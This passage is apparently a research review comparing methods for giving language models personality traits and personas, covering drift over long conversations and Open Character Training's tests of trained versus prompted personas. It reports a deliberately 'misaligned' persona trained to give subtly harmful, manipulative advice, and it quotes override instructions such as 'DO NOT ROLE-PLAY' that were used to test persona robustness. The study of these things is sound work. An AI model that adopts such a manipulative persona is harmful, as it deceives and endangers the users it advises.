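Every reply in BIG5-CHAT shows either a high or a low level of a trait, so a model trained on it with SFT would have to produce a reply at 3.7 without any training examples at that level.

Mixing warm and hostile examples under a single input wouldn't help much. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mixture, so a model trained on equal numbers of each should write a warm reply about half the time and a hostile one the other half. The average might be 3, but hardly any reply would be moderate.

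DPO has no natural stopping point either. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, even if the model is already agreeable enough. Stopping early gives a weaker trait, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues got extraversion levels in the right order by varying the number of SFT steps. But each level needs its own trained copy of the model, and the experimenter has to find the right number of steps by trial and error.

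The labels in the training data, rather than the SFT and DPO losses, limit how well either method can set a trait to an intermediate level. SFT can train a model to give moderate replies if the data include some. DPO can train it to favor a reply near the target over one that overshoots if the pairs are labeled that way.

### PsychAdapter: a number for every text

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PsychAdapter*, give the model trait scores as numbers instead of words. They used an existing statistical model to estimate the writer's traits from each post in a set of public blog and social media posts. During training, the language model receives these estimates at every layer and learns to predict each next word of the post. This is close to SFT, but with a continuous label on every example. A score of 0 is average, and +3 is about three standard deviations above it.

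In the fine-grained test, the model wrote texts with the trait set to −3, −1.5, 0, +1.5 and +3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assigned each set of texts to one of five levels, from very low to very high. Its accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 77.0%, depending on the base model and the opening words, compared with 20% for guessing. With Gemma 2B, accuracy was 77% for texts from PsychAdapter and 53% for texts from prompting. This comparison may overstate PsychAdapter's advantage, since models of that size are often bad at following instructions.

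Two psychologists also sorted texts into low, neutral and high, with an average accuracy of 87.3%. These results are good evidence that the texts are in the right order, but they don't show that a text written at +1.5 resembles what a person at +1.5 would write. The settings are also far apart, since only about 1 person in 740 scores above +3 in a normal distribution.

### How FATE-5 works

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) aim to set all five traits at once, each to an exact value from 0 to 100. A score of 3.7 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 67.5.

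A small network called the encoder turns the five numbers into 64 vectors, or "soft prompt" tokens. These go before the vectors for the words in the text, but don't correspond to any words themselves. Training changes only the encoder, not the language model's weights.

The encoder learns from two losses. One, the dialogue loss, is the SFT loss on about 46,000 replies. About 30,000 of these come from BIG5-CHAT, and each is marked high or low on one trait and neutral on the others. The other 16,000 are Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores, and these supply the intermediate values.

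The survey loss trains the model to answer questionnaire items as a person with the target profile would. Real answers aren't available for every possible profile, so Cho and colleagues calculate them. For a target $t$ on the 1-to-5 scale, the correct answer is $t$ rounded to a whole number, or $6-t$ rounded if the item is reversed. If $t$ is 3.7, the model should answer 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to an item about being quiet.

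This rounding makes the training signal coarser than the 0-to-100 input. Flipping the 2 gives another 4, so the target of 3.7 produces answers that score 4.0, as does every other target between 3.5 and 4.5. For targets spread evenly over the scale, rounding alone causes an error of about 0.29 points, or 7.2 on the 0-to-100 scale.

The second stage uses DPO to make the text more natural. For each of 200 random profiles, the model with its soft prompt writes five candidate replies on a topic. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rates how natural each one is and estimates the writer's profile. The reward is then

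$$r = \text{naturalness} - \lambda \times \text{RMSE between the estimated and target profiles}$$

The candidate with the highest reward becomes the chosen reply, and the one with the lowest the rejected reply. Suppose one candidate has a naturalness of 75 and a profile error of 40, and another has 50 and 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the value Cho and colleagues use, the rewards are 35 and 30, so the more natural reply is chosen. With $\lambda = 2$, they are −5 and 10, so the more accurate one is chosen. DPO trains a LoRA adapter on these pairs while the encoder stays fixed.

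### FATE-5's scores against four other methods

Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with Big5-Scaler prompts, steering vectors (the vector injection described earlier), a version of PsychAdapter, and DPG, in which a second network turns the target into a LoRA adjustment. They tested all five methods on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B, using two questionnaires not used to train FATE-5. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation for one trait at a time, then the error over 25 random profiles on the 0-to-100 scale.

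| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 / 20.7 | 0.86 / 18.0 | 0.65 / 25.4 |
| Steering vectors | 0.45 / 28.8 | 0.74 / 28.6 | 0.78 / 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 0.67 / 28.8 | 0.36 / 39.8 | 0.66 / 27.3 |
| DPG | 0.74 / 28.5 | 0.48 / 30.8 | 0.69 / 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 / 10.5 | 0.99 / 8.9 | 0.98 / 12.4 |

FATE-5 clearly outperforms the other methods on all three models. Its errors are 0.36 to 0.50 points on a 1-to-5 scale, so a request for 3.7 would typically produce a score between about 3.2 and 4.2. Rounding alone would cause errors of a similar size. Its correlations are also too high for a method that only turns a trait on or off.

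Prompting has the second-lowest error, at 0.72 to 1.02 points. The other three methods do about as well as always answering 50, which has an expected error of 28.9, and PsychAdapter on Gemma does clearly worse. These random profiles set all five traits, so leakage counts towards the error, but Cho and colleagues don't report it separately.

In the second test, two copies of a model, each with a random profile, talk for ten turns. Three language models judge which speaker has more of a given trait and rate how natural the dialogue is. The next table shows the percentage of correct trait judgements, and its last column has human ratings for a sample of the Llama dialogues.

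| Correct trait judgements (%) | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B | Llama-3-8B, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 63.7 | 65.3 | 51.3 | 73.3 |
| Steering vectors | 77.3 | 74.3 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DPG | 66.7 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

The naturalness ratings for the same dialogues run from 0 to 100.

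| Naturalness | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B | Llama-3-8B, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 39.4 | 54.1 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 2.6 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 14.7 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 53.6 |
| DPG | 33.8 | 34.8 | 26.9 | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 67.8 |

FATE-5's advantage here is that it produces a visible trait in fairly natural text. On the trait alone, the language-model judges rate another method higher for every base model, though a difference of two or three points means little with only 100 dialogues per method.

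This test can't show whether FATE-5 hits intermediate levels in conversation, because the judges only say which speaker is higher. A model that was fully extraverted for targets above 50 and fully introverted for targets below it would score about as well. If the targets are spread evenly, two speakers would fall on opposite sides of 50 half the time. The judges would get those pairs right and have to guess on the rest, which gives 75% overall. FATE-5 scored between 72.7% and 76.3%. So the evidence that it can produce an intermediate level such as 3.7 comes entirely from questionnaires.

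### Where the gain comes from

FATE-5 uses both numeric input and preference training. Numeric input alone can't explain its lead, because all five methods receive the same five numbers. To measure what DPO and the other parts contribute, Cho and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on Llama-3-8B.

| Version | Correct trait judgements (%) | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 |
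| Encoder without DPO | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| Encoder, SFT on the chosen replies instead of DPO | 69.7 | 41.3 |
| Numeric text prompt without DPO | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Numeric text prompt with DPO | 60.0 | 48.8 |
| Encoder with DPO but no survey loss | 51.3 | 34.2 |

DPO has an inconsistent effect on the trait, adding 4 points with the encoder but subtracting 9 with the numeric prompt. It makes the text somewhat more natural in both cases, which is why Cho and colleagues introduced it. SFT on the chosen replies gives most of the same improvement in naturalness, and the remaining differences between SFT and DPO are small enough to be due to chance.

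Removing the survey loss has the largest effect, lowering the trait judgements to 51.3%, about chance, even though this version still has the numeric input and DPO. Most of FATE-5's trait control therefore seems to come from training on questionnaire answers.

That makes the comparison with PsychAdapter and DPG unfair, because Cho and colleagues trained both on the same dialogues but without a survey loss. On the Llama model, both beat FATE-5's encoder when it was also trained without that loss. PsychAdapter might match FATE-5 if it were trained on calculated questionnaire answers too. The tested version of PsychAdapter also differs from the original in that it feeds the scores into only the middle half of the layers and keeps the base model frozen.

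The ablation table covers only dialogue, while FATE-5's largest lead is on the questionnaires. The survey loss is the most likely reason for that lead too, since it trains the model to turn a number into questionnaire answers. The test questionnaires and the conversational wording of their questions were new to the model, so it hadn't just memorized the items. But one of the questionnaires, the BFI-2, is an extension of the BFI, which was in the training set. An easy way to settle the matter would be to measure the encoder's questionnaire error without DPO, and then without the survey loss.

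Prompt wording also matters. The numeric text prompt in this table adds a short description to each number, for example "20/100 (very low)" followed by three adjectives. On the same model, it scored 5.3 points higher than the Big5-Scaler prompt on trait judgements and 6.8 points higher on naturalness. These gains are at least as large as those from adding DPO to the encoder.

### Language models as both trainer and judge

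Cho and colleagues use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to supply the reward for FATE-5's DPO stage, and three other language models, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to score most of the dialogues. This prevents FATE-5 from learning one judge's biases directly, but it doesn't help if all four models are biased toward the same kind of writing.

The human ratings provide a partial check on the judges' scores. The two sets of naturalness scores correlated at 0.84 over 50 dialogues, but they disagreed on the comparison that matters most here. On Llama, the language models rated FATE-5 as more natural than prompting, 43.0 to 39.4, while people rated prompting higher, 74.4 to 67.8. This disagreement would be expected if DPO had partly trained the model to write text that language models rate highly. It could also be chance, because people rated only ten dialogues per method.

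The reward also depends on Llama's estimate of a writer's whole profile from one short reply. If that estimate is too extreme, so that a slightly talkative reply scores 90 for extraversion, DPO will pull the model towards the wrong level. The human ratings can't reveal this error, because the raters too only chose which of two speakers had more of the trait.

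## Whether an induced trait lasts through a long conversation

In most of the tests so far, any trait instruction came just before the question. A model playing a tutor or a simulated patient may have to keep up a trait for fifty turns, with the instruction far back in the text. FATE-5's ten-turn dialogues are closer to this, but the judges compared the speakers over a whole dialogue, so the results wouldn't have shown whether a trait weakened towards the end.

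### How a prompted trait can fade

Suppose a trait instruction is 50 tokens long and each message adds 100. When the model writes its first reply, the instruction makes up a third of the text so far. By the 14th reply, after 27 messages, it makes up less than 2%.

A small share of the text could still have a large influence, because a network's attention layers weight some tokens more heavily than others. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the BIG5-CHAT team) measured how much of this weight went to the system prompt, the text that sets a chatbot's behaviour before the conversation starts. In one part of Llama 2 7B, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. When they forced the larger Llama 2 70B to give the system prompt more weight,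 it followed its instructions better, which is some evidence that lost attention causes the fading.

The conversation also influences the next reply. If a friendly user writes ten messages to a model that has been told to be rude, most of the text now suggests a friendly exchange. The model's own replies affect later ones too, because each reply, whether rude or mistakenly polite, becomes an example of how the model talks.

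Tosato and colleagues have evidence that a model's earlier answers affect later ones. They gave 23 models personality questionnaires one item at a time, with or without the earlier questions and answers in context, and measured how much the answer to each question varied between runs. Keeping the history made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. The history contained only questionnaire items (the longer of the two tests has 44), so the study didn't test drift in ordinary conversation.

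In a simplified picture, the log-odds of a disagreeable reply at turn $t$ are a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = w + a_t + c_t$$

Here $w$ is the effect of trait training, $a_t$ the effect of the instruction, and $c_t$ the effect of everything said so far. Prompting acts through $a_t$, which can shrink as the conversation grows, while training acts through $w$, which is present at every turn. Suppose a friendly conversation takes $c_t$ from −1 to −3. The chance of a disagreeable reply falls from 88% to 12% for a prompted model whose $a_t$ falls from 3 to 1, and from 73% to 27% for a trained model with $w = 2$ and no prompt. The trained model's trait lasts better, but the conversation still outweighs it. Real networks don't simply add these effects, and training may also have less effect in conversations unlike the training data.

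### Drift in prompted models

Kenneth Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced the user's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and started to follow the other copy's. GPT-3.5's score fell less, by 10%. Most of the prompts set rules rather than personality traits, and both models are now old.

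In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on something closer to a trait. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four language models read only those four turns and rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. When the persona prompt appeared only at the start, the mean total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, and it was still falling when the conversations ended.

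That is a very large drop, though some of it may come from a change of subject. The prompt told the student to talk about experiences at school, where symptoms come up naturally. If the friends had moved on to weekend plans by turn 20, a judge who saw only the latest turns would find fewer symptoms even in a consistent character. The study did not include a comparison with real students.

Models often drift towards the polite manner of an ordinary chatbot. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models with a sarcastic prompt became less hostile over 100 turns, especially DeepSeek and GPT, and models with a cold prompt became warmer. One explanation, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that without a human partner, a model's character converges to whatever its training reinforced most.

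An induced trait can also grow stronger during a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), symptom scores rose over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue in four of five models. Yet the same simulated patients were very consistent between separate conversations, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced an identical score in all 50 runs. Consistent scores across repeated runs are therefore poor evidence that a trait will remain stable within a conversation.

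Questionnaires may also miss drift that is obvious in the conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) also prompted models to play characters with ADHD, and compared the characters' self-reports with observers' ratings of what they said. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports moved by 0.2 points or less, but the observers' ratings of the most severe characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt presented the symptoms. A likely reason is that a question about symptoms points the model back to its persona description, while casual conversation doesn't. If so, a model could still score 4.8 for extraversion at turn 50 after thirty turns of reserved replies.

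### Repeating the prompt

The obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction, which puts it back near the end of the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues tried inserting the system prompt before user messages, hidden from the user. This reduced drift, especially in later rounds, but it took up space in the context window and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The extra space would hardly matter for a one-sentence trait instruction.

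Leins and colleagues compared repeating the full persona prompt with giving a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. They gave each one either at three fixed points in each conversation or whenever the score had moved far enough from its first value. They also tried having another model write a short correction based on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong.

| Intervention | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
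|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full prompt, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full prompt, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every intervention helped, but even the best left the score well below where it started. Waiting for drift before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

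The results probably understate how much repeating the prompt can help. The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when the interventions could begin to have an effect. By then, judging by its later rate of decline, the group without interventions had already lost about 8 of the 20 points it would lose in total. Each repeated prompt also applied to only one reply, and the experimenters then removed it from the text. Every rating covered two of the student's replies, so at least one of them was written without a fresh prompt.

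On the fixed schedule, the mean score rose by 0.8 points across intervals with a repeat of the full prompt and fell by 5.2 across intervals without one, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. Using five repeats instead of three barely changed the total drop, but both schedules had a repeat just before the final rating, so this comparison leaves out any dips between repeats. Leins and colleagues didn't test repeating the full prompt before every reply, which is probably what someone worried about drift would try first.

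The tailored instruction's 87% needs some caution because the instruction was written from scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges then rated. It may have partly told the model how to do well on the test, a concern that also applied to the longer prompts in BIG5-CHAT.

### Trained character also drifts

A chatbot's usual helpful manner comes largely from training, so it is a rough test of whether training makes a character permanent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this default character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using a direction in their activations that separates the assistant from other roles. The models moved away from the assistant most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed close to it in those about coding.

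So context can still weaken a character trained into the weights, and how much it does depends on the subject. But this evidence is about activations, which could shift some way along that direction without making the model sound any less helpful. Fine-tuning for one trait also changes a model much less than the training that produces a commercial assistant, so context may weaken that trait more easily.

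### Training for consistency over many turns

Most trait training uses single replies, as in BIG5-CHAT, so the model isn't trained to stay in character over a conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained on whole conversations. Their Llama 3.1 8B model played a therapy patient, a student or a conversation partner, with a persona description in the prompt. A larger Llama model judged whether each line was consistent with that description, and each conversation's score was the share of lines that passed.

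They compared the untrained model with three kinds of training. With SFT, the model learned to imitate conversations that untrained models had produced. With KTO, a relative of DPO, it learned from lines labelled good or bad one at a time instead of in pairs. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), it wrote its own conversations, and training reinforced the lines that the judge passed. KTO and PPO started from the SFT model. The table shows the therapy patient's scores.

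| Lines in conversation | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

PPO clearly did best, and its score fell half as much as the untrained model's. The scores are averages over whole conversations, so the last lines of the long ones were probably worse than the scores in the bottom row. Averaged over the four lengths, PPO raised consistency from 0.66 to 0.90 for the patient, from 0.82 to 0.99 for the student and from 0.62 to 0.98 for the conversation partner. The abstract puts the reduction in inconsistency at over 55%, which seems to understate the improvement, since the share of inconsistent lines fell by 72% for the patient and by at least 95% in the other two roles.

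The other two methods show that training on conversations isn't enough by itself. KTO did worse than no training for both the patient and the student. SFT did almost as well as PPO for the conversation partner (0.98), no better than the untrained model for the student, and worse than it for the patient. This may be partly because SFT's examples came from models that were drifting. For the conversation partner, two of the three models that supplied examples were much more consistent than untrained Llama, so SFT had more consistent examples to train on. The differences between SFT and the untrained model for the patient are uncertain, since each trained model seems to have been tested on only about ten conversations of each length.

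This comparison can't show whether training alone would make a trait last, because every model had the persona in its prompt. The score also doesn't measure the trait's level. For example, a model playing a very outgoing nurse may be just as extraverted after it contradicts itself by claiming to be a teacher, and a judge who checks each line for contradictions might find none if the model became only mildly outgoing.

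The judge also makes some odd decisions. One patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and puts his successes down to luck. When he tells the therapist that he feels he is "on borrowed time", the judge fails the line on the grounds that fear of failure doesn't fit his self-doubt, though most people would say it fits very well. Abdulhai and colleagues report 88% agreement between this judge and human raters on the therapy task, but a model trained to satisfy it could still learn to restate its symptoms in every line. A separate assessment of the trained patient gave it only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, which may be a sign of this.

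### An experiment that would settle it

No published study seems to have followed trait scores over many turns in both prompted and trained models. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers could train variants of one base model to be high or low in a single trait, using SFT and DPO on the BIG5-CHAT dialogues. They could then compare the variants, without a prompt, to the original model with a good trait prompt, given either once at the start or before every reply. Another pair of variants, trained on long conversations in character, would show whether training on single replies makes the trait fade.

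Each version would talk for 60 turns with a neutral partner and, separately, with a partner who shows the opposite trait. Neither partner would ask it to change its manner, since obeying such a request isn't drift. At turns 2, 10, 20, 40 and 60, the experimenter would send the same few everyday messages to a copy of the conversation, then discard the copy so that the test couldn't affect later turns. *SPASM* (2026) also asks the same questions at set turns, but it measures how far the meaning of the answers has moved from the first ones, which doesn't show whether the speaker has become more or less extraverted. Here, raters who didn't know the method or the turn would score each reply from 1 to 5 for the trait. A questionnaire given to another copy would show whether the drift also appears in self-reports.

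Studies should report trait separation at each turn and the fraction of the initial separation that remains. Suppose the prompted versions score 4.6 and 1.4 at the start and 3.9 and 2.7 at turn 60. Their separation falls from 3.2 to 1.2, so 38% remains. If the trained versions go from 4.0 and 2.2 to 3.8 and 2.4, their separation falls from 1.8 to 1.4, so 78% remains. The trained trait would be much steadier than the prompted one but only slightly stronger at turn 60.

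A further test could show what sustains the trait. At turn 40, the experimenter would replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones and leave everything else unchanged. If a trained model then sounded neutral, its earlier replies had been sustaining the trait, and the change in its weights was no longer enough to produce it.

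## Instructions to drop the persona: Open Character Training

A user may also end a persona by asking the model to drop it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) told models to stop role-playing, and trained personas survived this much more often than prompted ones. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* cites their work for the claim that training creates "a stable base persona", and describes prompting as "not stable". The experiment supports that claim less well than it seems to, because half of its instructions were to behave normally. After training, the persona is the model's normal behavior, so the model can follow those instructions without dropping it.

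### Eleven constitutions

AI companies use character training to shape how their chatbots behave, but they don't publish the full details. Maiya and colleagues released the first open version. Eight of their eleven personas, none of which are Big Five traits, are manners of speaking: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" is gentle and cares about all living beings, and "misaligned" gives harmful advice that looks helpful.

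Each persona has a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the remorseful persona's constitution, the assistant apologises for misunderstandings that weren't its fault, plays down its abilities, and keeps checking whether its help was good enough. Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on every constitution, producing 33 models.

### Distillation, then introspection

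Training begins with distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, has the constitution in its system prompt and answers user messages in character. The student answers the same messages with no persona instructions. DPO then uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one, with beta set to 0.1.

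Some of the messages come from LIMA, a general-purpose dataset. About 500 more per persona are new and meant to bring out its traits. One for the remorseful persona reads, "I feel like you just don't understand my questions." The distillation data average about 6 million tokens per combination of model and persona.

Different models wrote the two answers in each pair, so the answers differ in more than persona. DPO therefore also pushes the student towards GLM's vocabulary and habits. The BIG5-CHAT pairs had less of this problem because one model wrote both replies.

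In the introspection stage, the distilled model writes about its own character. It produces 10,000 answers to ten requests (one is for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself) and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant claimed in its biography that "Llama" was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The constitution is in the system prompt while the model writes, but Maiya and colleagues remove it before training the model on the 12,000 transcripts with one pass of SFT. The transcripts total about 8 million tokens on average for each model and persona.

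The finished models need no trait prompt, so they are like the single-trait variants described earlier and suit a test of contrary instructions.

### Testing whether the persona survives

Maiya and colleagues compared four ways to produce a persona: the constitution as a system prompt, activation steering (the vector injection described earlier), distillation alone, and the full training. Each model answered 500 user messages that weren't in the training data. It then answered them again with each of eight instructions added at the end, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only."

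To test whether the persona was still there, Open Character Training used a classifier trained to predict which of the eleven personas a reply came from. Its training data were ordinary replies from all four methods, so they included both prompted and trained sarcasm. All the personas answered the same messages, so the topic of a reply did not reveal its persona.

They report the classifier's F1 score, which combines two rates:

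$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of replies labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model. Recall, $R$, is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that the classifier labelled sarcastic. Suppose the sarcastic model wrote 50 replies, and the classifier labelled 60 replies sarcastic and was right about 45 of them. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. Random guessing among eleven personas would score about 0.09.

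The trained personas are easy to identify when the models are not told to drop them. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a replication with the released models and ten of the personas, reports F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma.

Maiya and colleagues plot F1 for the replies with an instruction to stop, averaged over the eight instructions. They found the system prompt particularly fragile, and models that relied on it often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average across the three models, and the full training did better than distillation alone.

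Steering may have done badly on Qwen partly because of how its strength was set. Maiya and colleagues tuned the strength by hand, to 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Blas and colleagues later showed that, for personality traits, a better way of setting the strength can change how steering ranks against prompting.

The F1 score also doesn't measure how much of a persona is left. An instruction could remove most of a model's sarcasm without lowering its score, because the other ten personas would have none and the classifier could still identify the sarcastic one from the little that remained.

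### What the eight instructions ask for

The instructions don't all require the same thing. The table shows whether a model that is now sarcastic by default could follow each one and still be sarcastic.

| Instruction | Could a sarcastic reply comply? |
|---|---|
| Ignore role-play and answer in a way true to "your real identity" | Yes |
| "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." | Yes |
| "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." | Yes |
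| Ignore earlier style instructions and answer as "you would normally" | Yes |
| Stop using any conversational style and respond naturally | Unclear |
| Answer like a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | Probably not |
| Use a "neutral, natural tone and style" | No |
| Try "VERY HARD" to be neutral | No |

The first four tell the model to be itself. For a prompted model, that means dropping the persona, because it comes from the system prompt and not the weights. The instruction to ignore earlier style instructions directly cancels that prompt. The trained model has no persona prompt to ignore, so it can obey all four without changing anything.

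Maiya and colleagues could defend the four instructions as a test of their hypothesis that a deeply learned trait should replace the model's default manner. Telling a model to behave normally is a sensible way to find out what its default is, and the instructions do provide good evidence that training changed it. But a system prompt doesn't change the default, so a prompted model that goes back to it has followed the instruction correctly. Its low score is weak evidence about whether prompted traits are unstable in normal use, when nobody tells the model to stop.

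The last three instructions are a fairer test of resistance because they ask both kinds of model to change their manner, but the published average combines them with the others. Suppose a trained model had an F1 of 0.9 on the first four instructions and 0.3 on the remaining four, while a prompted model had 0.2 on all eight. The averages would be 0.6 and 0.2, so the trained persona would look three times as robust. On the instructions that clearly ask for a different manner, the gap would be only 0.1. These numbers are invented, but separate results for each instruction would show whether the real scores follow a similar pattern.

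An opposing prompt, which names the opposite trait, avoids most of this ambiguity, since no one can comply with "be sincere" by being sarcastic.

### Was the system prompt a fair opponent?

The prompted models had some avoidable disadvantages. Maiya and colleagues refined the constitutions by looking at early *trained* models, then used the same text as the system prompt. They also put the same wording around it as they used for GLM, which they had found accepted the persona more readily if they gave it a name and described it as new. They don't describe a similar search for wording that suits the three small models.

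The system prompt also doesn't say what to do if a user asks the model to drop the persona. Its instruction not to disclose or comment on the traits doesn't cover this case. Adding a sentence such as "Keep this manner even if the user asks you to drop it" would make the conflict between the system prompt and the user's request explicit. Without that sentence, the experiment can't distinguish a weak persona from a reasonable decision to follow the most recent request.

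The trained student also learned from the replies of a stronger model, GLM, while the prompted student had to play the role unaided. Before answering, GLM received the start of a reasoning passage about expressing its traits. Some of the advantage attributed to training may therefore come from GLM's skill at playing the character. Using the student's own prompted replies as the chosen ones would test this. If training still made the persona more robust, a better teacher couldn't be the reason.

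This may matter less than it seems, since small models can often follow a constitution well enough when nothing contradicts it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that all the models it tested easily followed a constitution given in the prompt, but that Gemma models took on the character from training much more readily than Qwen models. Lambert, who co-wrote the Open Character Training paper, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that Qwen's existing personality is harder to edit than Llama's or Gemma's. He also says that the classifier method "needs more investment".

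### What SFT adds after DPO

A further test compares the distilled models with the fully trained ones. The original model writes the first reply to a user's message in the usual assistant manner. The user then writes "Tell me more", and a trained model continues. The user doesn't ask it to drop the persona, but the first reply is an example of the model without it.

| F1 score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
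|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection helped on all three models, and most on Qwen. The fully trained models score about as high here as the replication found in ordinary chat, so one neutral reply seems to have barely affected their personas. This test is better evidence of stability than the instructions to stop, because it doesn't use a request whose meaning depends on the method. But it covers only one follow-up turn and doesn't include prompting or steering, so it can't show that training beats them.

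These scores don't show that SFT works better than DPO, because the SFT stage starts from the DPO-trained model and there is no SFT-only condition. Introspection also adds 8 million tokens of new text, so any further training might have strengthened the persona, regardless of the loss.

The distillation stage isn't pure DPO either. Its loss for one pair is roughly

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{SFT}} + \text{drift penalty}$$

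where $\ell_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on the chosen reply. The drift penalty discourages large changes in the model's token probabilities. The SFT term helps to stop the chosen reply from becoming less probable, which DPO alone allows. So the "distillation only" models have already had some SFT, on GLM's replies.

The two stages also use different kinds of data, which could affect the test results. Each distillation example is a single message and reply, while the introspection data include 2,000 ten-turn conversations. Training on longer conversations may by itself make a model better at a second turn. The introspection data also consist largely of answers about who the model is and what it values, and two of the eight instructions tell the model to answer according to its "real identity" or what "feels most like you". SFT taught the models to connect such language with the persona,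 which would raise their scores on those two instructions.

DPO seems to instill much of the trait. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, tested versions of Qwen saved at different points during training for the loving persona. Much of the gain appeared during DPO, and some early DPO versions scored at least as high as the final DPO version. The version saved at the end of introspection was the most loving.

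A cleaner comparison would train one copy of the model with SFT on GLM's chosen replies and another with DPO on the full pairs, then give both the same introspection data, or none. Another experiment could vary the introspection data. *A list of research directions in character training* includes two related open questions: whether DPO is the best method for distillation, and how much the self-descriptions and the conversations each contribute.

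### Style or disposition

Maiya and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that trained character has more depth than role-play. But the classifier could do well by recognising style alone, without detecting anything about how the model makes decisions. The remorseful Llama model, when asked which five historical figures it would invite to dinner, begins by saying how unqualified it is to choose. The poetic one compares the population of the United States to rivers. A classifier could identify either reply from its first sentence.

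The examples in Open Character Training also show that a persona can change without much change in what the model does. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own manner. Open Character Training describes this as a change in manner more than content. Manner is a good thing to train, but this change is weak evidence that the model has acquired a deeper disposition.

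A high score may come from exaggeration. With the misaligned persona, Maiya and colleagues noticed that the distilled model's manipulative advice was more subtle, but the model often reverted to ordinary helpfulness. The fully trained model was more persistent and more blatant. One reply openly recommends "strategic manipulation techniques" to a user who wants control in a relationship. They suggest that there may be a trade-off between subtlety and robustness. If so, introspection raises the F1 score partly by exaggerating the persona.

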